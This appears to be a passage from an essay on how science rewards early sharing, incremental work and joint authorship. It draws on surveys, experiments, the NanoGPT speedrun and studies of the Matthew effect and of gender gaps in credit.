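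These figures don't show that most researchers share intermediate results promptly, because someone who had once posted a finished paper a few months before a journal printed it would count as having disclosed early. Thursby and colleagues also found that some scientists withhold crucial results when they present their work in public. Only about 6% of respondents disclosed early ideas before they were sure the results were valid. The drop from 67% to 6% fits Heesen's view that scientists share less when they get less credit for it, though they also have good reason not to announce things that may be wrong.

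The respondents' reasons fit several of the models. They most often wanted feedback, which none of the models includes, but they also wanted credit and collaborators. Some disclosed results to deter others from working on exactly the same problem, as Gill's leader does. Differences in beliefs about norms, competition and commercial use accounted for 70% of the variation between fields. Since these differences include beliefs about norms, the survey cannot separate Strevens's explanation from Heesen's.

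The researchers who shared least were the most worried about being scooped. This is compatible with the result that competition encourages sharing, because that result applies only where the early stages earn enough credit and other people share. The worry may also be exaggerated, as it is among structural biologists. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* reports that in a survey by bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, about 2% of respondents said posting a paper had made them lose priority or their choice of journal. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* adds that only 0.7% said it had kept them out of the journal they wanted. However, these respondents had mostly finished their work, and people with more to lose may not have posted anything.

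### What happens when everyone must share

Surveys cannot show how sharing affects research, because researchers who share differ in many ways from those who don't. Boudreau and Lakhani tested the effect in an experiment with 733 members of TopCoder, an online platform for programming contests. The participants had two weeks to solve a real problem from Harvard Medical School by writing a program that would annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately.

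The experimenters randomly assigned participants of similar skill to three groups. In the secret group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended, and the prize money went to the five best programs each week. In the open group, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. Half of this group's prize money went to the people who wrote the best programs, and half to the people whose earlier code those winners said they had used. A third group worked in secret for the first week and in the open for the second.

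| | Secret | Secret, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best program with the least work. Of its 33 members who submitted programs, 30 had read other people's code, about 34 programs each. The group quickly converged on the most promising approaches and improved them together, while people in the secret group often worked on poor ones.

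Active members of the open group also reported working less, an average of 10 hours compared with 14 in the secret group. Boudreau and Lakhani attribute this to weaker incentives, since people expect less reward when others can use their work immediately. The gap of 13 participants could be due to chance in groups of this size. The gap in the number of programs is far too large to be due to chance, but participants who could read other people's results also had less need to test their own ideas.

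The convergence is the more important risk. It helped in the experiment because the group settled on a good approach. When the best approach looks unpromising at first, as in Kitcher's fable of the tinker-toy models, a community that shares every step might abandon it too early. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that openness generally produces better results, and they ran only one group under each rule. The participants also did not choose whether to share, so the experiment cannot show whether Heesen's scientists would. It does show a drawback that his model leaves out, because the scientists in his game always work equally hard.

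### Sharing without a paper to show for it

Mathematicians have tried voluntarily sharing contributions much too small to publish. In 2009 Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project, a public online discussion in which anyone could help find a new proof of a known theorem, the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Participants posted partial ideas as they had them instead of developing them in private, and later projects have worked on open problems in the same way.

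The first Polymath project published its results under a collective pseudonym, which gave nobody individual credit. Banerjee and colleagues note that the Polymath wiki later began to publish details of each person's contributions. They also note that a core group of mathematicians committed to open discussion first and others then joined, which agrees with one of their theorems. Under that theorem, if the researchers who commit to sharing are together at least as able as any single outsider, proportional credit makes sharing the only equilibrium, because nobody working alone can expect to stay ahead of them.

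But the participants shared their ideas, often without formal credit, so credit cannot be their whole motive. They may have enjoyed the work, wanted the problem solved or hoped to impress colleagues reading the discussion. People who volunteer for such a project are probably less worried about credit than most, and the projects have remained small. Banerjee and colleagues think that such platforms will need a way to reward partial progress to grow.

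## How much small steps contribute and how they are rewarded

The Polymath volunteers found a proof together by posting ideas far too small to publish. If most knowledge grows this way, a community that rewards only finished theorems neglects most of the people who produce knowledge. But rewarding everyone for small steps, though it may be kind, does little for science if a few people make nearly all the advances.

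### Normal science and the Ortega hypothesis

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their careers taking small steps, in work he called *normal science*. They accept an earlier achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, as the model for their field and solve the puzzles it leaves open. They measure constants more precisely, bring predictions closer to observations and extend the theory to new cases.

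Kuhn called much of the work done in small steps "mopping-up", but he thought revolutions depended on it, because scientists notice that something is wrong only when they know exactly what to expect. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. That is roughly a hundredth of a degree, and nobody could have detected it without generations of observation and calculation. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the difference in 1915.

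Kuhn's argument shows that somebody has to do routine work, but it doesn't show that science needs all the people who do it. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset made the stronger claim in 1930, when he wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre". He was complaining about narrow specialists, but others found the idea comforting. Dixon (1972), in *Shoddy research*, described a widespread belief, uplifting for scientists doing routine work, that even the humblest of them provides material for a future Einstein or Darwin.

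The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole, who had trained under Merton at Columbia, called this the Ortega hypothesis. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), they tested it by examining whose work physicists cited. They found that a relatively small number of physicists had produced the work that later discoveries used, and that even minor papers disproportionately cited eminent scientists. The Coles suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

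Part of their result follows from how unequally citations are distributed. If a tenth of all papers receive half of all citations, then half the references in a typical paper will be to that tenth, whether the paper is trivial or brilliant. Comparing the references in good papers with those in ordinary ones is more informative. According to Nintil, a blog that reviews this literature, the Ortega hypothesis predicts that highly cited and moderately cited papers will cite medium-impact work equally often. The rival "Newton hypothesis", named after Newton's remark about the shoulders of giants, predicts that the best work relies more on earlier top work.

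In 2010 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues compared papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences. They report in *Do scientific advancements lean on the shoulders of giants* that highly cited papers in every field cited earlier highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers did. This favours Newton's view over Ortega's. But well-connected scientists may both cite famous colleagues more and be cited more themselves, which would produce the same pattern even if fame had little to do with usefulness.

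Citations also miss many small contributions. In the 1980s, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read fifteen papers on the history of genetics and found that the reference lists covered only about 30% of the earlier work that had visibly influenced the papers. Errors copied from one reference list to the next also suggest that many authors cite work they have not looked at, and the Coles' paper on the Ortega hypothesis has been cited this way.

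Suppose 200 chemists each measure the properties of one compound, and somebody compiles the results into a table that 1,000 later papers use. The compiler receives 1,000 citations and each chemist receives one. Judged by citations, the compiler contributed far more than any of the chemists, although the table would be empty without their measurements. Following chains of citations can reveal such indirect contributions. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpour and Benjamin Jones found that 80% of papers with at least one citation were linked, directly or through other papers, to a later patent. This fits better with Ortega's view that science depends on the work of many ordinary researchers, but a long enough chain can connect a paper to an invention that did not depend on it.

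The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the Coles' conclusion. Visible influence is highly concentrated, and many papers probably have little effect. But this doesn't show that science could do without less-cited scientists, because a famous result may rest on work that nobody cites, and nobody can reliably pick out the useful papers before they are written.

### Rewarding the number of papers

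Darwin objected to the custom of attaching the first describer's name to a species' name because it rewarded describers regardless of the quality of their work. He was classifying barnacles at the time and had to sort through earlier naturalists' careless descriptions. In 1849 he told the naturalist Hugh Strickland that bad work would continue as long as "species-mongers" had "their vanity tickled" by seeing their names attached to species they had described in two or three lines.

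Counting papers creates the same problem. If a hiring committee gives one point for each paper, a scientist who divides a study into three papers triples her score without learning anything more. In 1981 the journalist William Broad popularised the term *least publishable unit*, an ironic name for the smallest amount of research that a journal will accept. The astronomers Heuritsch interviewed knew the practice of dividing studies this way as salami slicing, which she attributes to an "evaluation gap", the difference between what indicators measure and what researchers in the field regard as good work.

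Researchers disagree about whether counting papers lowers the quality of a whole country's research. In the 1990s the Australian government began to distribute some university funding according to the number of publications, and scientists clearly responded by publishing more. The bibliometrician Linda Butler found that output rose most in journals with little impact. But Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues re-examined the case in 2017 and concluded that the impact of Australian research had improved.

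A small paper can be a real step or just a slice of a larger study. A mathematician who publishes a useful lemma separately lets others start using it. A medical team that reports the men and the women from one trial in separate papers makes readers find both to learn whether the drug works. A sensible test is whether somebody could use one part without the other. When papers are simply counted, the lemma and the report on half the trial each count as one.

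### Rewarding novelty

Journals can discourage researchers from slicing one study into several papers by requiring each paper to contain something new, but this also discourages people from checking and improving what is already known. In 2012, Matthew Makel and colleagues searched the 100 leading psychology journals from 1900 onwards and estimated that only 1.07% of the articles were replications, or repeats of earlier studies.

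Negative results are scarce too, and journals are partly responsible. Under a format called a Registered Report, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the outcome whatever it is. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. Authors may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, but that could hardly explain the whole difference. Scientists who test an idea carefully and find that it fails seem either to get much less reward for the work or never to submit it.

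People who build shared tools often go uncited even when others use them. James Howison and Julia Bullard examined 90 biology articles in 2016 and found that only 31% to 43% of software mentions included a formal citation. The other mentions would have added nothing to the citation count of a programmer whose career depends on it.

Many scientists complain instead that reviewers dislike new ideas. The best data on journals come from Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), who studied 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in a manuscript's reference list were. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Conventionality helped even more, with a difference of 16.3 points. A manuscript could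 be both novel and conventional if it combined mostly familiar sources with a few surprising ones.

Funders may be more cautious than journals about novel work. In a 2016 experiment, Kevin Boudreau, Karim Lakhani and two colleagues randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, who made 2,130 evaluations. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They were judging work that nobody had done yet, whereas journal reviewers could see whether a strange idea had produced results.

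Committees may also undervalue novel work when they look at citations too soon. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found in 2017 that about 11% of papers from 2001 cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel of these papers were more likely to become highly cited in the long run, but they appeared in less prestigious journals and took longer to gain recognition.

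These findings are consistent with the neglect of replications and tools, because an unusual reference list is only one kind of novelty. A replication may be very valuable to a field even if it has no novelty by this measure. The reward system can therefore give too little support to unusual proposals while also placing too much weight on surprise in finished papers.

### Whether papers have become less disruptive

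Some scientists fear that rewards for safe, publishable work have already changed what science produces. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that both had become steadily less *disruptive*, meaning less likely to replace the work they built on.

Their measure, the CD index, looks at later papers that cite a given paper or anything in its reference list. Let *F* be the number that cite only the paper, *B* the number that cite both it and something in its reference list, and *R* the number that cite only works in the list. Then

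CD = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*).

If 10 later papers cite only a new paper, 30 cite both it and the older works it builds on, and 60 cite only the older works, the new paper's disruption index is (10 − 30)/100, or −0.2. The maximum is 1, when all the later papers cite the new paper and none cite the older works. Between 1945 and 2010, the average index fell by 92% in the social sciences and by almost 100% in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell as the number of other papers grew.

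Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the decline comes from faulty records. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, *B* and *R* are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score. Such gaps are more common for older papers. If 30% of the papers from one year had no recorded references, they alone would add 0.3 to that year's average. Alexander Petersen and colleagues also objected that reference lists have grown longer, which gives later authors more chances to cite a predecessor and so lowers the index. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains when they exclude papers without references, but its size is still disputed.

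Even a real decline would be weak evidence that science is getting worse, because the index gives a low score to any improvement that people cite together with the work it improves. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which made it practical to calculate how electrons behave in molecules and solids, scores −0.22. A committee that rewarded disruption would have to count that paper against Kohn, although he received a Nobel Prize for this line of work.

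### Incremental work at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers often reject a paper because it is "incremental". The organisers have tried to discourage this. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, told its reviewers in 2025 that originality does not require an entirely new method, and that new insight into existing methods or improved efficiency can be equally valuable. ICML told its reviewers the same year that an original paper might combine existing ideas or remove a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem. For its 2026 conference, ICLR told reviewers not to reject a paper merely because its results fall short of the best known.

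*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal founded in 2022, goes further than the conferences. Its reviewers must decide whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, and they may not reject a sound paper for lacking novelty or impact. The conferences have limited places and still ask reviewers to judge significance. Their guidance broadens what may count as a contribution but gives reviewers no way to weigh a reliable 2% improvement against a striking idea that may not work. Organisers probably give this advice because some reviewers do not already follow it.

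Work on data has particularly low status. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people building AI systems in India, Africa and the United States for a 2021 paper whose title begins with the remark "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work". Of those interviewed, 92% had suffered harmful consequences from neglected data problems.

### Many small gains or a few large ones

Machine learning researchers can compare small and large contributions unusually directly, by training a model with and without a particular change and measuring how much computing it saves. Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that the total saving between 2012 and 2023 reduced the computing needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000.

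In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible for that progress. They varied one component of a small model at a time, such as the way it tracks the order of words. Most changes reduced the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes achieved only 7.9, partly because some changes have overlapping effects. If researchers each claim credit for the gain from their own change, together they can therefore claim more progress than the field has made.

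Two changes became more valuable as the models grew. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The other was "Chinchilla" scaling, which divides computing power better between model size and the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that at 2023 scale these two changes reduced the computing power needed by factors of 352 and 3.7, while all the small changes together reduced it by a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the two large changes made up 88% of the progress they could explain.

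This apparently strong evidence for giants depends on a bold extrapolation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out in its newsletter that Gundlach and colleagues inferred savings at about 10²³ operations from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. The two large changes also contain smaller ones. The Transformer combined attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, all of which other researchers had already introduced. It can count as one giant step or as the last of several steps, depending on where the measurement begins.

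Better data may matter more than any of these designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, a September 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han trained small models with public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data saved a factor of 12.0 and newer methods a factor of 3.7. They estimate the joint gain at a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate factors. They also warn that many design improvements made it possible to train large models at all, a benefit that an experiment on small models cannot show.

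Their result suggests that the work that has saved the most computing, at least at small scale, has the least prestige in machine learning. Much of that work consisted of extracting text from web pages and filtering it, which many reviewers would consider incremental. But estimates of this kind depend heavily on what researchers choose to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates describe three different things, even though they all seem to show the computing requirement halving every six to eight months.

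### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, records who made each small improvement and how much it helped. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors as fast as they can, until it predicts unseen web text about as well as a reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 did. The starting point, in May 2024, was code by Andrej Karpathy and others that took 45 minutes. Keller Jordan, who runs the competition, keeps a table of the improvements on the project page, *modded-nanogpt*. Each row gives the new time, the date, the contributors, a short description of the change and a log of the run. Entrants must run their code enough times to show that the probability of reaching the target by luck is below 1%.

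By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and made training 31 times as fast, cutting it to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the records by how original the ideas were. Changes that it considered shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new library, together made training about 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One contributor made training 30% faster largely through a shallow change, switching to FlexAttention, a library that other people had written.

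*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records since January 2025 with the gain from each. The median record saved about 1%. The first 74, none of which saved more than 8.1%, brought the time down from 214.2 seconds to 67.6. One entry that combined several changes then cut it to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026 Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds. He had used idle processors to build a table of which words tend to follow a given phrase in the training text, and he gave the model the most likely words as hints.

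| Improvement since January 2025 | Seconds saved | Share of all seconds saved | Share of progress on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 records of up to 8.1% each | 146.6 | 71% | 33% |
| One entry combining several changes | 27.7 | 13% | 15% |
| Brunborg's hints | 33.2 | 16% | 51% |

The small steps contributed most of the progress measured in seconds saved, but only a third of it on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the time counts equally. The logarithmic scale seems fairer here, because a 1% improvement may take the same work whether a run takes 200 seconds or 40, but it saves two seconds in the first case and less than half a second in the second. Neither scale can separate Brunborg's idea from the earlier work it built on, since he started from code that contained everyone else's improvements, and the previous entry already included a large table of word sequences.

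The competition rewards contributions that might otherwise go unnoticed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 post, notes that many of the improvements from that period had not been published elsewhere. A contributor can claim a 1% gain right away, without writing a paper or making the gain sound revolutionary. Rivals can then use the code immediately, much as they do in Heesen's model when early stages earn enough credit.

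Other people have also used the results. Developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, a method from the speedrun for adjusting a model during training. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that he could train a model better than GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019, and that many of his latest improvements had come from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). Another group has copied the format for models that analyse tables of data, and *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports a record 81 times as fast as the starting point.

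The table of records is a less complete account of who deserves credit. It lists the person who submitted a change, even if the idea came from a paper or a library. By METR's classification, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. The people who wrote FlexAttention did more for that 30% gain than the contributor who adopted it, but they did not enter the competition. METR also notes that failed attempts leave no record, although a contestant who rules out a tempting idea may save others from trying it. An improvement that works only on much larger models gets no credit either.

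AI systems have given some idea of how much unsuccessful work can precede a record. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents made about 10,000 runs. Their best result took 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline, and relied heavily on methods that human contestants had recently posted. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

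Prime Intellect had the agents write thank-you notes to the people whose work they had used. Both named more than a dozen contributors or methods, while the table would have credited one new record. The company also found that removing components from its best combination improved the result by about 20 steps. A change can help when it is first added but hurt after later changes, and the table records only the gain measured when it was added.

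## How credit for joint work is divided

The table of speedrun records lists what each entry changed, but a scientific paper usually gives only a list of authors, so readers have to guess who did what.

Instead of guessing how much each author contributed, a hiring committee could count papers. It could give every author full credit for a paper or divide one unit of credit equally among them. Suppose two economists can each write two papers alone, or write the same four papers together. With full credit, working together raises each economist's total from two to four, although they have produced nothing extra, so authors are tempted to add names that don't belong on a paper. With equal division, each has two either way. But if a third colleague could improve one of the joint papers by 10%, adding her name would still reduce each original author's credit for it from 0.5 to about 0.37, so they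 would be tempted to leave her off despite her contribution.

Most readers divide credit less mechanically, using the order of the names and what they already know about the people.

### Author order and the will to collaborate

In many fields the first author is the person who contributed most. Biologists often also list the head of the laboratory last. Handfield and Zollman (2025) point out in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* that a last author may have had the whole idea or may be coasting on the work of junior colleagues. Mathematicians and economists often list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did more.

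Alphabetical order still affects careers, because readers tend to remember the first name. In 2006 Liran Einav and Leeat Yariv found that economists with surnames early in the alphabet were more likely to have tenure at leading American departments. They found no such pattern in psychology, where authors do not use alphabetical order.

Handfield and Zollman asked how these conventions affect researchers' willingness to work together. In their model, two researchers learn how much each has contributed and then decide whether to publish jointly or separately. A joint paper is worth more than two separate ones. Readers can judge its total value, but they must estimate each author's share from the order of the names and what they expected beforehand. If the researchers publish separately, readers see exactly what each did.

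Suppose the two parts are worth 100 units of credit when published separately and 120 together. Either researcher is equally likely to be the main contributor, who did between 50% and 80% of the work, with every share in that range equally likely.

When authors are listed alphabetically, readers credit each with 60 units. Anyone who did more than 60% of the work would do better alone, so the collaboration fails in two cases out of three. When authors are listed by contribution, readers assume that the first author did 65% of the work, the average share for a main contributor, and so give her 78 units and her colleague 42. She refuses if she did more than 78% of the work, and he refuses if he did more than 42%. They publish together when her share is between 58% and 78%, so the collaboration fails in one case out of three.

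Handfield and Zollman call these two reasons for refusing "main contributor resentment" and "second contributor resentment". They found that listing authors by contribution lost fewer valuable collaborations than the other conventions under most of the conditions they tried. The other conventions did slightly better in some cases where working together was quite valuable and readers already expected very unequal contributions.

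An earlier model by Maxim Engers and colleagues also supported listing authors by contribution. It assumed that the authors would collaborate and examined how much effort each would make. If readers always split the credit equally between two authors, one whose extra work adds 10 units to the paper's value gets credit for only 5.

Both results depend on simplified assumptions. In Handfield and Zollman's model, researchers can always publish their parts separately, as a mathematician can publish a lemma. An immunologist who ran half the tests in a study usually has nothing she could publish alone, so she is more likely to stay on the paper, resent it, and turn down the next project. The model also has only two authors and leaves out the time people spend arguing over whose name comes first.

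### Bylines with thousands of names

Particle physicists have largely stopped trying to show individual contributions in the author list. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors. The names and institutions took up 24 of the paper's 33 pages. Each collaboration normally lists all its qualified members alphabetically on every physics paper, including members who took no part in the analysis. To qualify, newcomers must do technical work for the experiment, such as calibrating a detector.

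This rule helps people who would fare badly if names were ordered by contribution. A physicist who keeps a detector running contributes a little to hundreds of papers and may not be the main contributor to any of them. The rule also prevents quarrels over the order of names. But if a member works an extra month on one analysis, outsiders can't see that in the byline. Employers therefore have to rely on letters of recommendation, internal reports and invitations to present results at conferences. People inside the collaboration control most of this information, so a junior physicist depends heavily on senior colleagues to describe her work fairly.

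Prizes make the difficulty of dividing credit obvious. At most three people can share a Nobel Prize in Physics. The 2013 prize went to François Englert and Peter Higgs for the theory behind the Higgs boson, and none of the thousands of experimenters who had found the particle shared it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton wrote that every award with a fixed number of places leaves some people in a "forty-first chair". The phrase refers to the French Academy, which had only forty seats and never included Descartes, Pascal or Molière.

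### The Matthew effect

In that paper, Merton mainly examined how readers divide credit between famous and unknown scientists. He relied on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. One physicist told her that on a joint paper "the man who's best known gets more credit". A chemist said that people who saw his name on a paper tended to forget the other names. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have are given more and those who have little lose even that. He found the laureates credible because they benefited from the injustice they described.

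Many laureates tried to correct this imbalance in credit. Zuckerman found that they often gave first place to a junior colleague, and did so much more often after winning the prize. Some left their own names off papers altogether. One doubted that the order of names made much difference: "If my name is last, people will credit me anyway for the whole thing." This may be why heads of laboratories accept last place so readily. Handfield and Zollman offer a more complicated explanation, in which the people with the most to lose from failed collaborations learn fastest to give way. They suggest that senior scientists with many projects may have the most to lose, but admit that nobody has measured whether juniors in insecure jobs have more at stake.

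A famous co-author can harm a young scientist who is looking for a job, because employers wonder how much of the work was hers. Merton reported that the harm is often temporary, because people revise their opinion of her earlier papers if she goes on to do good work independently. One laureate in physics had received too little credit when he was unknown and suspected that he now received too much. Merton called this "rough-hewn justice", but only scientists who stay in science long enough to become famous benefit from it.

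Credit can go to the wrong person even when the famous scientist's name is not on the paper. Merton's 1988 sequel, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, includes the case of S. K. Roy, an Indian student of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Roy ran important experiments on improving rice, and Haldane thought he deserved about 95% of the credit. But Roy had no doctorate, and Haldane expected people to reason that "either the research is no good, or I did it."

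Merton also thought the Matthew effect might benefit science by helping people decide what to read. Studies from the 1960s suggested that an individual chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. About half the research reports in the core psychology journals were read by 1% or less of psychologists within a couple of months. Psychologists chose between 15% and 23% of the articles they read because of who had written them. A famous name can therefore get a good paper noticed. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put it on, the student would not get enough credit.

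Famous names can help readers choose what to read, but that doesn't justify giving famous researchers the credit for joint work. Readers could pick up a paper because of a laureate's name and then credit the student who did the work. But they seldom know who did it, and they remember the name that attracted them.

Merton recognised that the Matthew effect violates universalism when reputation replaces judgment. The physicist Lord Rayleigh's name was once missing from a paper he submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it.

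### What Merton owed to Zuckerman

Merton published the 1968 paper under his name alone. When he reprinted it in 1973, he acknowledged that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews and other material that "the paper should have appeared under joint authorship". He repeated the admission in a 1988 footnote and added that writing a paper does not necessarily entitle someone to be its only author.

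Merton mentioned Zuckerman repeatedly in the original paper, so he had not hidden the source of his evidence. By his own account of scientific property, citation gave her the recognition she was due. But readers take a citation to mean that an author used someone's results, not that the person helped to make the argument, as a place in the byline would show. Her interviews supplied both the evidence for the Matthew effect and the laureates' own explanations of it. In 1993 the historian Margaret Rossiter coined the term "Matilda effect", after the American suffragist Matilda Joslyn Gage, for the tendency to overlook women's scientific work or credit it to men.

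### Whether a famous name changes the verdict

Famous scientists may receive more credit because their work is better, so a test of the Matthew effect has to keep the work the same. The biologists Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby came close to such a test by accident. In 1966 they published two papers in the same issue of a journal. Hubby's name came first on the paper describing a method, and Lewontin's came first on the paper applying it to natural populations. They alternated the order because they regarded the pair as a single collaboration. By 1985 the method paper had about 310 citations and the other about 525. They attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, since Lewontin was much better known among population geneticists. But population geneticists may also have found the results more useful than the method.

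In an experiment reported in *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, then a little-known young researcher. The researchers explain in *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review* that they submitted it to a real journal, the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

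| Name that reviewers saw | Share who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua, the young researcher | 65% |

The paper was the same each time, so the names almost certainly caused most of the difference. More people also agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name, which could have changed the mix of reviewers a little. The paper did worse with an unknown name than with no name, so hiding authors' names would help newcomers and remove famous authors' advantage. However, the experiment used only one paper, and reviewers may rely less on names when a paper's quality is easier to judge.

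Evidence from biomedical research suggests that status has a much smaller effect on papers already in print. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder, appoints scientists as investigators, which is a great honour. An appointment cannot improve a paper that the scientist has already published, so any extra citations must come from other causes, such as the author's new status. Compared with papers by other prize-winning scientists, matched by journal, year, position in the author list and citations so far, papers from the year before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years. The matched papers averaged 68 citations in total. Most older papers gained little or nothing. The gain was larger for unusually novel papers and for papers in less prestigious journals, where readers have less evidence of quality besides the author's name.

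### Women's joint papers

A reader who cannot tell who did the work may also guess from an author's sex. In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020) studied 613 economists who came up for tenure (a permanent post) at 35 leading American departments between 1985 and 2014. About 73% of the men and 52% of the women received tenure, although the women had published about as many papers.

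Most of the gap between men's and women's tenure rates came from joint papers. Each additional joint paper raised a man's chance of tenure by 7.4 percentage points and a woman's by 4.7, holding journal quality, citations and other differences constant. When all the coauthors were men, the increase was 7.8 points for a man and 1.8 for a woman. A paper written only with other women raised a woman's chance by about 10 points, though few women had such papers and the estimate is imprecise. Women who wrote all their papers alone had about the same chance of tenure as men, but women who wrote all their papers jointly had about a 37% chance, compared with 72% for men.

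A joint paper helped a man's case for tenure about three-quarters as much as a paper he had written alone, so two men who wrote a paper together received credit for about one and a half papers in total. Tenure committees were evidently not dividing a fixed amount of credit among coauthors.

Publication records can't rule out that women contributed less to the papers they wrote with men, so Sarsons and colleagues also ran two experiments. In one, participants saw the combined quiz score of a man and a woman and predicted how well each would do in future. They expected the woman to do worse when the quiz was on a stereotypically male subject, but expected the two to do equally well when the subject was stereotypically female. In the other, personnel managers made similar judgments, and their beliefs about men's and women's abilities explained much of the gap in credit. The experiments show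 that people divide credit unequally, but a quiz is much simpler than a research paper, so they don't show how much of the tenure gap comes from such judgments. Sarsons and colleagues calculate that treating women's and men's papers alike would close about 39% of the tenure gap.

Economists usually list authors alphabetically, which probably worsens the penalty for women because the order doesn't show a committee who contributed most. Sarsons had earlier studied sociology, where authors more often appear in order of contribution, and found no similar penalty.

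The paper on credit for joint work began as two overlapping projects. Sarsons designed one of its two experiments, and Gërxhani, Reuben and Schram designed the other. A journal had already conditionally accepted Sarsons's paper when the other three saw it. They wrote to her and to the editors, and the four agreed to merge their projects.

### People missing from the byline

Tenure records show only how committees treat people named on papers. To find people whose names are missing, Ross, Glennon and colleagues used universities' payroll records in *Women are credited less in science than men* (2022). They identified 128,859 people who had worked on 9,778 American research teams and checked who was named on the teams' 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents.

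Women made up 48% of the workforce but only 35% of those ever named as authors. Part of the gap arose because nearly half of the women were research staff, who seldom become authors, compared with 29% of the men. But there was also a gap within the same job. Among graduate students, 21% of men and 15% of women appeared on at least one article or patent. When Ross and colleagues compared people in the same team with the same job title and similar time on the project, women were 13% less likely than men to be named on a given article and 58% less likely to be named on a given patent.

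These percentages are relative differences between very low rates. Ross and colleagues counted everyone who had been on a team a year earlier as a possible author of all its articles and patents, so the average chance of being named on any one was only about 3%. A 13% gap is therefore less than half a percentage point per article, though it adds up over a career. Payroll records also do not show who did what, so two technicians with the same title may have made very different contributions, and some of the people left out may not have earned authorship. In a correction, Ross and colleagues (2023) also stopped describing the gap as statistically significant in nearly every job and most fields, and wrote only that it "remains" in them.

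Their survey of 2,660 scientists supports the same conclusion. About 43% of the women and 38% of the men said colleagues had left them off a paper they had contributed to, and 49% of the women and 39% of the men said others had underestimated their contribution. Respondents complained that the rules for authorship were often unclear and that senior scientists decided as they liked. The high percentages among men suggest that unclear rules are a problem for everyone.

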